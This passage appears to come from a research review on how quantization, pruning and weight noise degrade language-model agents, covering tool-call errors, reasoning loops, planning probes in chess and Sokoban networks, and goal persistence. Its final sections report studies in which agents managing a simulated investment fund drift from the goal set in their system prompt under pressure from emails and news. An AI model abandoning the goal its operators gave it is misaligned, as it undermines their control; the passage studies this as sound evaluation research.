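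Failed calls also came in runs, which breaks the assumption that steps fail independently. In one episode, the 4-bit agent correctly diagnosed that the phone was stuck on an old network and had the customer fix it. It then failed because it kept calling tools that only the customer could use. This was hardly a planning failure in the usual sense, since the diagnosis was correct, although a plan that includes an impossible action is arguably a bad one.

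### Why existing weaknesses grow

Almost none of the 4-bit version's errors were new. Only 3 of its 1,646 calls to unavailable tools named a tool that the original had never tried to use. The original made 649 such calls, and how often each tool was called correlated at 0.97 between the two versions. Nearly all of these tools were real but belonged to the customer.

Jang and colleagues explain this by margins, much as Bullinaria did for small networks. If the original model is only slightly more likely to ask the customer to run a check than to run it itself, a small shift can reverse that choice, but it would hardly ever make the model call a tool it previously had almost no chance of calling. Rounding therefore tends to make mistakes more frequent where the model was already close to making them. The logs contained no token probabilities, so the researchers couldn't check the margins directly.

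The pattern across tasks fits this account less well. The error rate rose by about 17.6 points whether the original model had made the error rarely or often on that task. So a task's original error rate was a poor guide to how much the rate would rise, even though the mistakes were of kinds the original model also made.

A weakness visible in the original model doesn't always grow at 4 bits either. Another Gemma-4 model, which uses only part of its network for each token, made nearly the same share of these errors at 16 bits (19.3%) but rose only to 23.1% at 4 bits, which could be chance. Of ten combinations of model and task type, only Gemma-4-31B on telecom tasks showed a large rise. An older Qwen model had a clear but tiny rise on one task type, from 0.26% to 1.21%. Each 4-bit version also has just one set of rounding errors, and Kaya's experiments showed how much such a set can differ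 from random errors of the same size, so the doubling in Gemma-4-31B may be specific to that one copy.

Jang and colleagues tested only rounding, but they expect pruning and other weight changes to have the same effect if those changes shift a model's outputs at random. Gaussian noise would be an easy way to test this, since several draws would show whether the same familiar errors increase every time.

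An intervention shows that the 4-bit model still had the ability it seemed to have lost. Whenever the agent made a call that didn't fit its tools, the researchers told it so and asked for a corrected one. Calls to unavailable tools fell from 38.3% to 2.9%, and the success rate rose by 5.9 points to 71.3%, higher than the original model scored without this help.

### Different routes to the same score

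Quantization can also change how an agent reaches its answer. *Beyond Accuracy* (Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues, 2026) tested 4-bit versions of four coding models on 115 competition problems, three times each. The agents could run and revise their code, with up to five tool calls per problem. No model's accuracy fell by a statistically significant amount.

Over the three runs, the original 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder produced 27 correct solutions, 17 of them without running any code. After compression with AWQ, it produced 25, all after running code at least once. Its first attempts may have got worse, with the chance to revise making up for it, or it may just have become more inclined to test code that was already right. The counts are consistent with both explanations because they record only whether the model used the tool.

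Devstral, a 24-billion-parameter model built for agents, changed in the opposite direction. After compression with GPTQ, it made a valid tool call on only 1.2% of problems, down from 8.7%. Fewer of its failures were crashes, and more were wrong answers or timeouts. Mehboob and colleagues found this shift in failures under both compression methods, and it is too large to be due to chance. These results are evidence against a universal order in which agents' skills fail, since the same kind of compression made one model rely on its tool and another almost stop using it.

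The lack of a significant drop in accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 13.9% to 10.7% with AWQ, losing nearly a quarter of its successes, but it solved so few problems that the drop could be due to chance. Five tool calls are also too few to reveal an added risk of 0.3% per call, which would reduce successes by only about 1.5%.

### What would go beyond compounding

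To test whether perturbing a model's weights hurts long tasks more than accumulating errors predict, a researcher could save the state of a task at many points in the original model's sessions. The perturbed copy would take only the next step from each saved state, which would show how much more often it fails at each kind of step. Multiplying the chances of success at each step, with an allowance for errors the agent can undo, would give a predicted success rate for the whole task. If the perturbed copy did worse than predicted when it worked through the whole task alone, errors at isolated steps would not fully explain the loss.

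The most likely explanations for the shortfall are failure to keep to a plan and self-conditioning. Sinha and colleagues corrected a model's earlier mistakes in its record, and doing the same for the damaged copy would help separate the two. If the shortfall disappeared, the copy's own errors were causing it. If it remained, planning would be a more plausible cause, though difficulty with long inputs could have the same effect.

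A simpler check needs only the success rates of the original model and the damaged copy at several task lengths. If damage adds the same risk to every step, the logarithm of the ratio of the copy's success rate to the original's falls linearly with task length. A copy that keeps 90% of the original's success rate at 50 steps should keep 0.9³, or 73%, at 150. If it kept only 40%, the loss would be more than compounding predicts. A loss that was already large on the shortest tasks and hardly grew with length would instead suggest damage to something the agent does once, such as making the initial plan.

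Longer tasks often have harder steps too, so such a curve could mislead for the reasons Zhao gives. Zhao's paired design avoids this problem by using the same opening steps in a short and a long version of each task. Running both versions on the original model and on noisy copies would show whether the extra length lowers performance more when noise is added. Benchmark designers could partly avoid the problem by recording whether each run was still correct at a fixed checkpoint.

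The closest existing evidence shows no such effect. Jang and colleagues found that the 4-bit version of Gemma-4-31B called unavailable tools 1.3 to 2.0 times as often as the original at every stage of the conversation, with no steady rise. If rounding made the model gradually lose track of its instructions, the extra errors should have been concentrated late in the conversation. But these telecom conversations lasted only about 16 turns, and the effect might take much longer to appear.

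DeepSWE's tasks are long enough, but measuring the risk that each call ruins a task would be laborious. Reliably distinguishing a risk of 0.6% per call from one of 0.9% takes about 13,000 graded calls from each version of the model. One pass through the benchmark produces about 17,000, which is enough. The main difficulty is deciding which calls ruined a task, because a fatal mistake in a large program may look reasonable until the final tests fail.

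## Does long reasoning within one answer fail in its own way?

A failed command or a customer's reply can alert an agent to its mistakes. A reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers, may produce thousands of tokens with nothing new to read except its own text. If damaged weights make it repeat itself or doubt a correct result, it gets no outside feedback to help it recover.

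Undamaged reasoning models usually score higher when allowed to write more, an effect called test-time scaling. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) tested whether this benefit remains after whole layers are removed.

### Removing one, two or three layers

The experiments reduced the number of layers in Qwen3-8B, which has 36, and s1.1-7B, which has 28, in three ways. ShortGPT removes the layers that least change the signals passing through them. Reverse-order pruning removes the deepest layers except the last one. LaCo merges neighbouring layers into one.

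In one experiment, Qwen3-8B's score on MMLU fell gradually as ShortGPT removed layers. Its score on AIME24, the 2024 AIME competition, collapsed after one layer was removed and was near zero once a tenth of the layers were gone. AIME24 requires longer reasoning, but it is also far harder, and the software that ran both tests normally scores MMLU by comparing the likelihoods the model assigns to the answer choices. Damaged models are generally better at choosing answers than at writing them, so some of the difference would appear even if long reasoning were no more fragile than short reasoning.

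The same model was less impaired in the paper's main experiments. After losing one layer, Qwen3-8B still improved as its thinking budget rose from 512 to 8,192 tokens, and it roughly matched the original on a set of graduate-level science questions. The paper doesn't explain why these results differ from those of the opening experiment, but the test settings probably account for much of the difference. The opening experiment used the software's default settings, which usually mean greedy decoding, while the main experiments chose tokens with some randomness (a temperature of 1) and averaged three runs. In a later test of different temperatures, with one layer removed and a budget of 512 tokens, accuracy on AIME24 was 19% at a temperature of 0 and 35% at a temperature of 1.

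Extra thinking still seems to help Qwen3-8B after it loses two layers, so Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the benefit collapses completely with two or three layers gone is probably a little too strong. In their sweep, at a temperature of 1 and averaged over the three methods, a sixteenfold increase in the thinking budget raised AIME24 accuracy from 35% to 45% with one layer removed, and from 8% to 15% with two removed. The smaller s1.1-7B lost much of the benefit with one layer removed, and with two removed its accuracy stayed flat or fell as the budget grew.

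More attempts didn't close the gap either. When the researchers let Qwen3-8B answer each AIME24 problem up to 32 times and counted it as solved if any answer was right, copies missing two or more layers still scored well below the original. They also tried removing each layer individually, and almost every removal reduced the benefit of longer thinking. This is the closest equivalent here to testing several random draws, and it suggests the result probably doesn't depend on one unlucky choice of layer.

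### Loops, and failures without loops

The damaged models often got stuck repeating themselves. In one problem, a copy of s1.1-7B correctly identified the prime number it needed, 17, and then repeatedly wrote that 17 divides 83521 − 17. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as looping if any sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least ten times. The table gives the share of answers that looped.

| | Original | ShortGPT, 1 layer | ShortGPT, 2 layers | Reverse-order, 1 layer | Reverse-order, 2 layers | LaCo, 1 layer | LaCo, 2 layers |
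|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B | 30% | 83% | 87% | 97% | 63% | 77% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10% | 40% | 100% | 53% | 87% | 3% | 10% |

LaCo caused no extra loops in Qwen3-8B, but the model still lost much of its ability on hard problems. After light fine-tuning, which probably changed the model little, the copy with one merged layer solved 93% of MATH-500 but only 17% of AIME24. The reverse-order copy had looped in about half of its answers, yet it solved 57% of AIME24 after the same fine-tuning.

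Heavier fine-tuning supports the same conclusion. Training on 1,000 or 10,000 worked solutions cut the loops to 0–3%, but it didn't restore the original accuracy, and the gap to the undamaged model widened as the thinking budget grew. On the prime number problem, the fine-tuned copy no longer repeated itself, but it made an arithmetic mistake, settled on 11 instead of 17 and gave a wrong answer. The larger training set worked better, so a much larger one might do better still.

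Self-correction also declined. After the researchers filtered out the loops, another language model, GPT-4o mini, counted how often s1.1-7B checked its work, backtracked, or broke a problem into subgoals. These are the average counts per AIME24 answer for the original model and for the copy with one layer removed by ShortGPT.

| | Original | One layer removed | Removed, then fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
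| Checking | 2.2 | 0.9 | 2.3 |
| Backtracking | 2.1 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| Setting subgoals | 5.0 | 2.4 | 4.1 |

After fine-tuning, checking and backtracking returned to at least 88% of their original frequency in all six damaged copies, while setting subgoals returned to between 60 and 83%. The researchers' conclusion that fine-tuning mostly failed to restore these habits is therefore clearly true only of subgoals. That shortfall is interesting because setting subgoals is the closest thing to planning in these data. However, the solutions used for fine-tuning may teach a style with fewer stated subgoals, and the researchers report no counts for an undamaged model fine-tuned on the same solutions. The drop before fine-tuning is also hard to interpret, because an answer that soon falls into a loop has less text in which these habits could appear.

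### Why accumulating errors could produce loops

The compounding model could explain why extra thinking stops helping, since each step adds another chance of error, but it doesn't predict loops. If a language model had an independent 10% chance of repeating the passage it had just written, it would repeat it nine times in a row about once in a billion tries.

But errors caused by damaged weights are not independent, because the damage stays the same while the model writes. A copy that wrongly rechecks a result will tend to do so again whenever it returns to a similar point. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) showed that small errors of this kind can cause loops by themselves in small networks trained on an artificial path-finding task. They also point out that a model assigns a higher probability to continuing a repetition the longer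 it goes on.

They describe another mechanism, which links loops to difficulty. Suppose a model should move on to the next step of a proof with probability 1 − p and restate something it already knows with probability p. If it can't tell the right next step from n − 1 wrong ones, training teaches it to give each of the n steps a probability of (1 − p)/n. With p = 0.3 and n = 1, the next step has a probability of 70%, so greedy decoding makes progress. With n = 5, each possible step has only 14%, so greedy decoding chooses the restatement, at 30%, and will probably choose it again next time. Damage that made the model worse at telling possible next steps apart might have the same effect as a harder problem.

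Undamaged models also loop more on hard problems. With greedy decoding, the 1.5-billion-parameter model OpenThinker3 looped in 51% of its answers to the hardest AIME problems and 13% of its answers to the easiest. Loops are therefore evidence against independent errors, but only weak evidence that damage breaks some special faculty for long reasoning. Removing a layer may cause loops just by making every problem harder for the model.

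Wang and colleagues think the fault goes deeper than repetition, partly because discouraging repetition didn't help. Their strongest penalty on repeated tokens reduced AIME24 accuracy from 48% to 12% in copies of Qwen3-8B missing one layer. However, they report no results for the undamaged model under the same penalty, which might have hurt it as badly because mathematics requires a good deal of legitimate repetition.

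A gentler penalty helped in a much larger model. *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts* (Jha, 2026) studied a 122-billion-parameter model whose layers each contain 256 small networks, called experts, and which uses only a few of them for each token. With three quarters of the experts removed, the model looped until it ran out of tokens on 44 of 120 programming problems. A flat penalty on recently used tokens reduced this to 25 and raised the number of solved problems from 71 to 86, but a later test on other problems found a smaller gain that could be due to chance.

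Jha also tried stopping each reply as soon as it began to loop and starting again, up to three times in all. On 130 new problems, this raised the number solved from 89 to 104. The weights were the same on every attempt, so at least 15 of the original failures came from an unlucky line of reasoning rather than a complete loss of the ability to solve the problem.

### Loops and hesitation after rounding

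Rounding can cause similar failures, but it doesn't always. Jha's pruned model had 2-bit weights, and the unpruned version with the same 2-bit weights solved 107 of the 120 problems and never looped on any of them. Removing the experts therefore caused the loops in this model.

In smaller models, 2-bit rounding alone was enough to cause a loss of test-time scaling. In *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models*, Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues (2026) rounded Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters. The larger model's accuracy fell only from 96% to 93% on GSM8K, but from 93% to 65% on MATH-500 and from 70% to 17% on AIME. Raising the rounded model's token limit from 4,000 to 32,000 hardly changed its accuracy on science questions, although the original model improved. So the loss of test-time scaling isn't specific to removing layers.

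The 8-billion-parameter model looped even on easy tasks that don't need a long argument, and its answers became long because it failed to stop. It finished its reasoning on only 27% of GSM8K problems and 32% of WinoGrande questions, which ask what a word in a short sentence refers to.

A damaged model may also find the right answer, then keep reasoning and abandon it. Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, rounded the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 3 bits with AWQ. Its errors on MATH-500 rose from 72 to 265 out of 500, and its average answer grew from 5,200 tokens to 23,400. In 139 of the 265 errors, or 52%, the model had reached the correct solution but failed to give it as its answer, compared with 19 errors for the original model. This kind of error accounts for 62% of the increase, and the rest consists mainly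 of ordinary mistakes in logic, arithmetic or format.

The 52% may overstate how much ability survived, because a model that writes 23,400 tokens passes through many possible answers and can hit the right one by luck. But an experiment on single words supports the explanation. Lotfi and colleagues gave both versions of the model identical text and compared their probabilities for the next token. The probabilities differed most where the rounded model went on to write words like "wait", "but" and "alternatively", and least where it wrote mathematical symbols. The differences also tended to be larger where the original model was less sure what to write next (a rank correlation of 0.92), so the margin explanation also applies to the decision whether to carry on or reconsider.

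Lotfi and colleagues then made 50 such words slightly less likely, without changing any weights. Accuracy rose from 47.0% to 61.2%, and the number of abandoned correct answers fell from 139 to 58. Penalizing 50 random words had no such effect. They suggest that pruning and other changes to the weights might disturb the same uncertain points, but they tested only rounding.

### Separating difficulty from length

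Harder problems usually need longer answers, so most of these results can't show whether difficulty or length matters. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, tested seven reasoning models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. With the better of two rounding methods, each model lost less than 3 points on average over five tests with 4-bit weights, and between 1.7 and 13.4 points with 3-bit weights. Smaller models tended to lose more, but a 70-billion-parameter Llama lost 7.2 points at 3 bits, while a 7-billion-parameter Qwen lost only 1.7.

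Liu and colleagues conclude that performance drops more on harder tasks. The table shows four models' scores before and after 3-bit rounding with AWQ. The number in brackets, f, is the factor by which the risk per step would have to grow to explain the drop in score.

| Model | AIME (120 problems) | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 7 billion | 45.0 → 30.0 (1.5) | 94.6 → 89.8 (1.9) | 91.4 → 89.0 (1.3) |
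| Llama, 8 billion | 34.2 → 15.0 (1.8) | 89.6 → 79.2 (2.1) | 88.8 → 84.8 (1.4) |
| Llama, 70 billion | 59.2 → 42.5 (1.6) | 96.0 → 92.0 (2.0) | 94.1 → 93.5 (1.1) |
| QwQ, 32 billion | 73.3 → 58.3 (1.7) | 96.0 → 95.6 (1.1) | 96.3 → 95.9 (1.1) |

AIME loses by far the most points, but in three of the four models the factor is larger for MATH-500. Most of the extra loss on AIME is therefore to be expected on a test the model already often fails. The factors for the easier tests are rough, because a few flawed questions that every model gets wrong would pull them down. The rounding method also matters. QwQ lost less than 1 point on AIME with GPTQ, but 15 with AWQ.

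Within MATH-500, the harder levels had both longer answers and larger losses, so the effects of difficulty and length can't be separated there either. Long answers can also be a result of failure. *Know When to Stop* describes an undamaged 4-billion-parameter model that, on hard problems, either answered in under 2,000 tokens and was right 88% of the time, or ran for 10,000 to 25,000 tokens and was right 0.6% of the time. A strong link between long answers and wrong ones therefore doesn't show that length causes errors.

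*Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (Lian, Krichene and colleagues, 2026) best separates the effect of reasoning length from that of starting accuracy. Three of its tests had fairly similar starting accuracy but needed very different amounts of reasoning. They were GSM8K, BBH (a mixed set of reasoning puzzles) and MBPP (short programming tasks). The table gives results for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, on 100 questions per test.

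| | GSM8K | BBH | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, tokens of reasoning | 1,139 | 2,674 | 4,692 |
| Original, accuracy | 94% | 87% | 92% |
| Plain rounding, 4 bits | 91% | 84% | 65% |
| AWQ, 3 bits | 89% | 78% | 41% |
| GPTQ, 3 bits | 92% | 85% | 88% |

Plain rounding and AWQ did much more harm on MBPP, the test with the longest reasoning, than on the other two. The original model scored as well on MBPP as on the others, so difficulty, as measured by that score, can't explain the difference. If every token carried the same added risk of error, the loss on GSM8K under plain rounding would imply an MBPP score of about 80%, but the actual score was 65%. Sampling error on GSM8K could account for much of that gap. MBPP is also the only programming test of the three, and code may be more fragile than arithmetic for reasons unrelated to length. GPTQ did little harm on any of the tests, so the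 pattern depends on the particular rounding errors.

Quantizing to 3 bits with AWQ lengthened the average MBPP answer from 4,692 tokens to 49,609, so many of the failures must have been runaway answers rather than programs with one wrong step.

### From removed layers to random noise

No published experiment seems to have added Gaussian noise to a reasoning model's weights and then measured looping or answer length. Applying the layer-removal results to random noise is therefore an inference, and a model may tolerate one much better than the other.

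Plain rounding is the closest test, because it involves no calibration. When Lian and colleagues used it to reduce a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to 4 bits, average accuracy on six reasoning tests hardly changed (74.8% before, 75.6% after), but the model's reasoning became 43% longer on average. If the errors had only accumulated, accuracy would have fallen. This suggests that fairly unstructured damage can disrupt when a model stops reasoning, even when it is too mild to measurably harm the answers. This is only one set of rounding errors in one model, though a 4-billion-parameter model showed almost the same increase in length along with a real loss of accuracy.

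The small models that Roll and colleagues damaged at random also fell into loops, but they did no long reasoning.

*Beyond Autoregression* (2026) tests a perturbation closer to Gaussian noise but doesn't measure reasoning. It concerns analog chips, which store weights imprecisely, and diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage over several rounds instead of writing one token after another. Diffusion models withstood 1.4 to 3 times as much weight noise, presumably compared with ordinary language models. This may be because a model that can revise its text is less likely to be stuck with an early mistake, but the two kinds of model differ in many other ways.

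## Have planning and goal persistence been tested directly?

A damaged agent may fail a long task because it made a bad plan, carried out a good plan badly, or drifted towards another goal. The failure alone doesn't show which skill it has lost, but researchers can measure each one separately.

- Making a plan: the model writes out every step before taking any. In Blocksworld, it reads how some blocks are stacked, how they should end up, and the rules for moving them. The prompt in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) asks for the full list of moves and nothing else, and a program can check whether the list works.
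- Carrying out a supplied plan: the model gets a correct plan and only has to follow it. The running-total task that Sinha and colleagues used is close to this, because every turn told the model which word to look up. A Blocksworld version would give the model a correct list of moves to make one tool call at a time.
- Keeping a goal: the model gets a goal, then works for many steps while something tempts it away. An agent told to minimise the carbon emissions of an investment fund might receive emails arguing for higher profits.

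In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B answer questions by moving through a network of linked facts. When the model picked whichever link looked best at each step, it often went wrong almost immediately and rarely recovered. A version that looked ahead before choosing did better. But when the researchers forced a correct first step, all the methods did equally well, so most of the trouble came from one early choice. The same test would help diagnose a damaged model. If the model succeeded after a forced first step, its ability to carry out the rest must have survived.

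Agents can also fail to finish a task because they lose track of their progress. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to keep working until a program had verified a set number of distinct items. Agents could fail by submitting duplicates or by declaring the job finished too early. In some settings standard agents never succeeded, but a controller that tracked the remaining work raised success to 25–50%, so at least part of the problem was failure to track progress rather than loss of the goal.

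### A compression benchmark with separate scores

The broadest test of these skills in damaged models is ACBench. In *Can Compressed LLMs Truly Act?*, Dong, Tang and colleagues (2025) ran it on 15 models with up to 32 billion parameters. They rounded weights to 4 bits with GPTQ and AWQ, and tested some 8-bit versions. They also removed half the weights using WANDA, the similar method SparseGPT, or magnitude pruning, which deletes the smallest weights. Each pruning method had a stricter form that removes exactly two of every group of four weights.

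ACBench covers workflow planning, tool use, long contexts and "real-world applications". In workflow planning, the model breaks a task into steps without carrying them out. The model's F1 score combines the share of its steps that are correct with the share of necessary steps it included. In the real-world applications, an agent acts over many turns in settings such as text adventures, a simulated science laboratory and planning puzzles, and it gets credit for partial progress.

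Dong and colleagues conclude that 4-bit rounding reduces performance by 1–3% on workflow planning and tool use but by 10–15% on real-world applications. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B, scored out of 100. The real-world figure is the average progress across five environments, including the planning puzzles.

| | Original | GPTQ, 4 bits | AWQ, 4 bits | WANDA, two of every four weights removed |
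|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow planning | 44 | 44 | 46 | 46 |
| Tool use | 70 | 71 | 70 | 53 |
| Finding a passage in a long text | 99 | 95 | 94 | 83 |
| Real-world applications | 27 | 24 | 27 | 4 |
| Planning puzzles only | 34 | 23 | 27 | 1 |

Real-world applications fell most, but the 10–15% figure is not general, because AWQ caused no average loss in this model. In the WANDA column, the pruned model wrote workflows as well as before but made hardly any progress in any environment. If anything, this suggests that making a plan is more robust than acting on one, the opposite of what one would expect if damage removed planning first.

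This evidence is limited for several reasons. A workflow can earn partial credit with some steps missing, whereas an agent has to issue many exact commands in a row. Every compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B scored zero on one of the six groups of workflow tasks. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen scored about 68 on the same group, so something was probably wrong with the format or the scoring. InternLM2.5-7B scored only 22 on workflows after the same pruning, though Dong and colleagues list no score for the original model.

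The planning puzzles don't stand out consistently either. Both 4-bit rounding methods, GPTQ and AWQ, lowered Qwen2.5-7B's progress on them but raised InternLM2.5-7B's, from 18 to 25 with GPTQ and to 19 with AWQ. With only 60 puzzles, changes of this size could easily be due to chance.

One rounded model did get much worse at workflow planning. Qwen2.5-14B's score fell from 69 to 36 with GPTQ but stayed at 69 with AWQ, which uses the same number of bits, so the damage must be specific to the GPTQ copy, perhaps because the conversion went wrong. Dong and colleagues list no tool-use scores for that copy, so it is hard to know whether it lost planning in particular or was damaged more generally.

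The tool-use test scores planning separately, and its results show how easily the answer format can make damage look selective. The model had to answer either in plain text or in JSON, a data format in which a missing bracket can spoil the whole answer. The table shows how much of its original score Qwen2.5-7B kept after SparseGPT removed two of every four weights.

| Skill | Plain text | JSON |
|---|---|---|
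| Following instructions | 29% | 44% |
| Planning | 88% | 9% |
| Reasoning | 88% | 57% |
| Retrieval | 95% | 48% |
| Understanding | 110% | 51% |

Planning survived about as well as reasoning in plain text, but in JSON it appeared to be by far the most fragile skill. This is likely because a plan contains several tool calls, and the test's queries need 5.8 on average. If the pruned model wrote each call correctly 66% of the time, it would get 0.66^5.8, or 9%, of whole plans right.

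Output format can also distort the original model's score. Mistral-7B scored zero for planning in JSON before compression, and 70% after WANDA removed half its weights. Pruning is very unlikely to have improved its planning ability that much, so the zero probably reflects trouble with the format.

Long-context retrieval matters for goal persistence because an agent usually has to find its goal in a prompt that keeps growing. Rounding did little harm when models had to find one fact in up to 40,000 tokens of text, but pruned versions of InternLM2.5-7B got worse beyond about 20,000 tokens. Some of the other long-context results are unreliable. For example, the original InternLM scored 50 at finding a passage, while the version rounded with AWQ scored 99.5, which suggests a fault in how the original was tested.

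### Disabling look-ahead in a chess network

In a few small networks, researchers have found signals that carry a plan, so they can interfere with planning directly. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network that proposes moves in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. The researchers ran it without the engine's usual search, so any look-ahead had to happen inside the network. They used about 22,500 puzzles that it solved but a weaker network didn't. The network keeps a separate set of signals for each of the board's 64 squares.

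For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board, such as adding a piece, that altered the best move. They then copied the signals for one square from the altered board into the network while it worked on the original. When they did this in one of the middle layers for the square where the player's second move would land, the log odds of the correct first move fell by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a 50% probability to 13%.

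As a control, they tried 61 other squares and kept the most damaging one in each puzzle. Even that square reduced the log odds by only 0.55, which would lower a probability of 50% to about 37%.

The researchers also set a single number to zero in one attention head (a unit that carries information between squares). That number controls the flow of information from the future move's square to the first move's square. In more than 10% of puzzles, this did at least as much damage as lowering a probability from 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 numbers to zero had a much smaller effect.

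A broader intervention blocked information from leaving the future square through heads that follow the moving piece's movement pattern, such as "rook heads" for a rook. It did that much damage in 60% of puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking information from a random square, had little effect.

These controls are good evidence that the network uses look-ahead, but they don't show that routine play survives without it. All the puzzles probably required look-ahead, and the experiments measured the odds of the right move rather than the quality of whole games. The interventions also differed from puzzle to puzzle because the important squares did, so a fixed change to the weights couldn't reproduce them. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the same network can process information up to seven moves ahead and along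 several lines of play, so look-ahead may depend on more than one head.

A wrong move after damage wouldn't prove that look-ahead had failed, either. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, collected 8,648 puzzles in which the undamaged network found the right move in a middle layer and then chose another. Its look-ahead was working normally, but the later layers biased its choice toward safer play. Steering the network away from that bias recovered the right move in 71.7% of such puzzles. Noise that strengthened the bias could look exactly like a loss of planning.

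### Redirecting a Sokoban agent

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) changed an agent's plan rather than disabling it. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a bad push can make the level impossible. The researchers trained simple classifiers to read the agent's plan from its internal signals. For each square, the classifiers predict the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it.

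The researchers also took vectors from each classifier and added them to the agent's signals. In levels with a short route and a long one, they added the vector for "never" along the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table gives success rates for two of the agent's three layers, over 200 levels for each type of route. The controls used random vectors of similar length.

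| | Plan vectors | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own route, first layer | 94.6% | 33.7% |
| Agent's own route, last layer | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, first layer | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Box's route, last layer | 80.6% | 4.1% |

After the intervention, the agent followed a different plan but could still walk, push boxes and finish the level. The intervention clearly changed its planning while sparing routine competence.

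The random vectors worked surprisingly often, but very unevenly. In the last layer, they changed the agent's own route in 27.8% of levels on average, with a standard deviation of 38 points across five vectors, so at least one must have succeeded in more than two thirds of the levels. The network's small size may partly explain their success. Each vector has 32 numbers, so a random one typically has about 18% of its length along any chosen direction. With 4,096 numbers, a common size in language models, that falls to 1.6%, and a random vector would be much less likely to resemble one that represents a plan.

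Both experiments suggest that selective damage to planning is possible, but the researchers knew which signals to change. Gaussian noise would disturb the chess network's look-ahead heads along with everything else. Planning would fail first only if those heads were more sensitive to noise than the parts that routine play depends on, and we can't infer that from having found the heads.

### Weight noise in game-playing agents and errors in world models

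Neither of those experiments changed the weights. *An Atari Model Zoo* (2018) reports an experiment that added increasingly strong Gaussian noise to the weights of agents trained to play Atari games. Agents trained with two of the training methods, A2C and Impala, were relatively robust, but there was no clear overall trend. The experiment compared training methods rather than skills, so the results don't show whether planning failed before quick reactions. It also perturbed only the convolutional layers, which process the image, so an agent could have failed because it misread the screen.

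There is more evidence on world models, networks that predict the results of possible actions. A separate search procedure uses these predictions to compare actions and pick the most promising. *An Empirical Study of World Model Quantization* (2026) reports that very low-bit rounding caused the search's objective to stop matching success at the task, and extra rounds of search helped little or made results worse. On a task called PushT, rounding mainly harmed planning rather than the model's ability to reconstruct images.

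This result doesn't by itself show selective damage to planning, because the researchers rounded the model that makes the predictions, not the search procedure that uses them. The search had worse predictions to work from, and errors in the model's initial encoding of the scene carried through every later step. A language model has to both predict and search with the same weights, so it might fail differently.

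*Rethinking Planning Recovery in Quantized Latent World Models* (2026) found that calibration restored such planners almost to their original performance after rounding to 4 bits. The researchers also injected artificial errors, modelled on real rounding errors, at controlled strengths. Some models that had planned well after rounding were more sensitive to these errors than models that had planned badly. A model may therefore plan well after rounding only because its rounding errors happen to be mild, and it could still be vulnerable to random noise.

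### Measuring whether an agent keeps its goal

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured goal drift by having language models manage a simulated investment fund. The system prompt gives the agent a goal, either to maximise profits or to minimise emissions, and every stock serves one goal or the other. News articles and emails then press it towards the opposite goal, without ever instructing it to switch. The basic score is

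drift = share of budget invested in line with the goal without pressure − the same share under pressure

If an agent invests 80% of its budget in line with its goal when there is no pressure and 60% under pressure, its drift is 0.2. Negative values count as zero.

In a harder version, the agent first pursues the opposite goal as a temporary step and must then return to its main one. A second score measures drift through inaction, the failure to sell the stocks bought during the first phase. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs that required this switch, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a first phase of only 16 steps. Drift through inaction was generally larger than drift through action.

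Prompt length didn't seem to be the main cause of drift. When Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with one repeated token, keeping the length the same, most drift scores were much lower. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with meaningless text, drift grew with the number of such replies. They suggest that agents drift largely by copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour, though most of the correlations behind this were not statistically significant. If they are right, weight noise could increase drift by making an agent repeat itself more, or reduce it by disrupting the copying.

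The formula can give misleading results for a damaged agent. Suppose the original invests 95% in line with its goal without pressure and 90% with it, while a noisy copy invests 70% and 60%. Measured against its own baseline, the copy's drift is 0.10, twice the original's 0.05. Measured against the original's 95%, it would be 0.35, but most of that would be general incompetence. Heavier damage can even lower the drift score. A copy that manages only 10% without pressure can't have a drift above 0.10, so an agent that can barely trade would appear to stick to its goal.

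Detecting drift in newer models takes a harder test. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found almost no drift over 30 steps in any model except GPT-4o mini. But several of the others began to drift when they took over from GPT-4o mini partway through, with its record of bad trades in their prompt. This version would be useful for studying damage because an original model and its noisy copy could continue from exactly the same record.

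Menon and colleagues also saw models that seemed to have the right goal but didn't fully act on it. When the goal switched from emissions to profits, the models put new money into profitable stocks but kept their old ones. This wouldn't be a lost goal if the agent simply failed to sell the old stocks. Internal signals might help distinguish losing a goal from failing to act on it. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) identifies attention heads that represent a language model's current sub-goal throughout its work on that sub-goal. If those heads still represented the sub-goal in a randomly perturbed copy that acted wrongly, the fault would more likely be in execution.

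No published study seems to have measured goal drift in a language-model agent after adding noise to its weights, rounding them or pruning them, so it is an open question whether such damage weakens goal persistence before other abilities.

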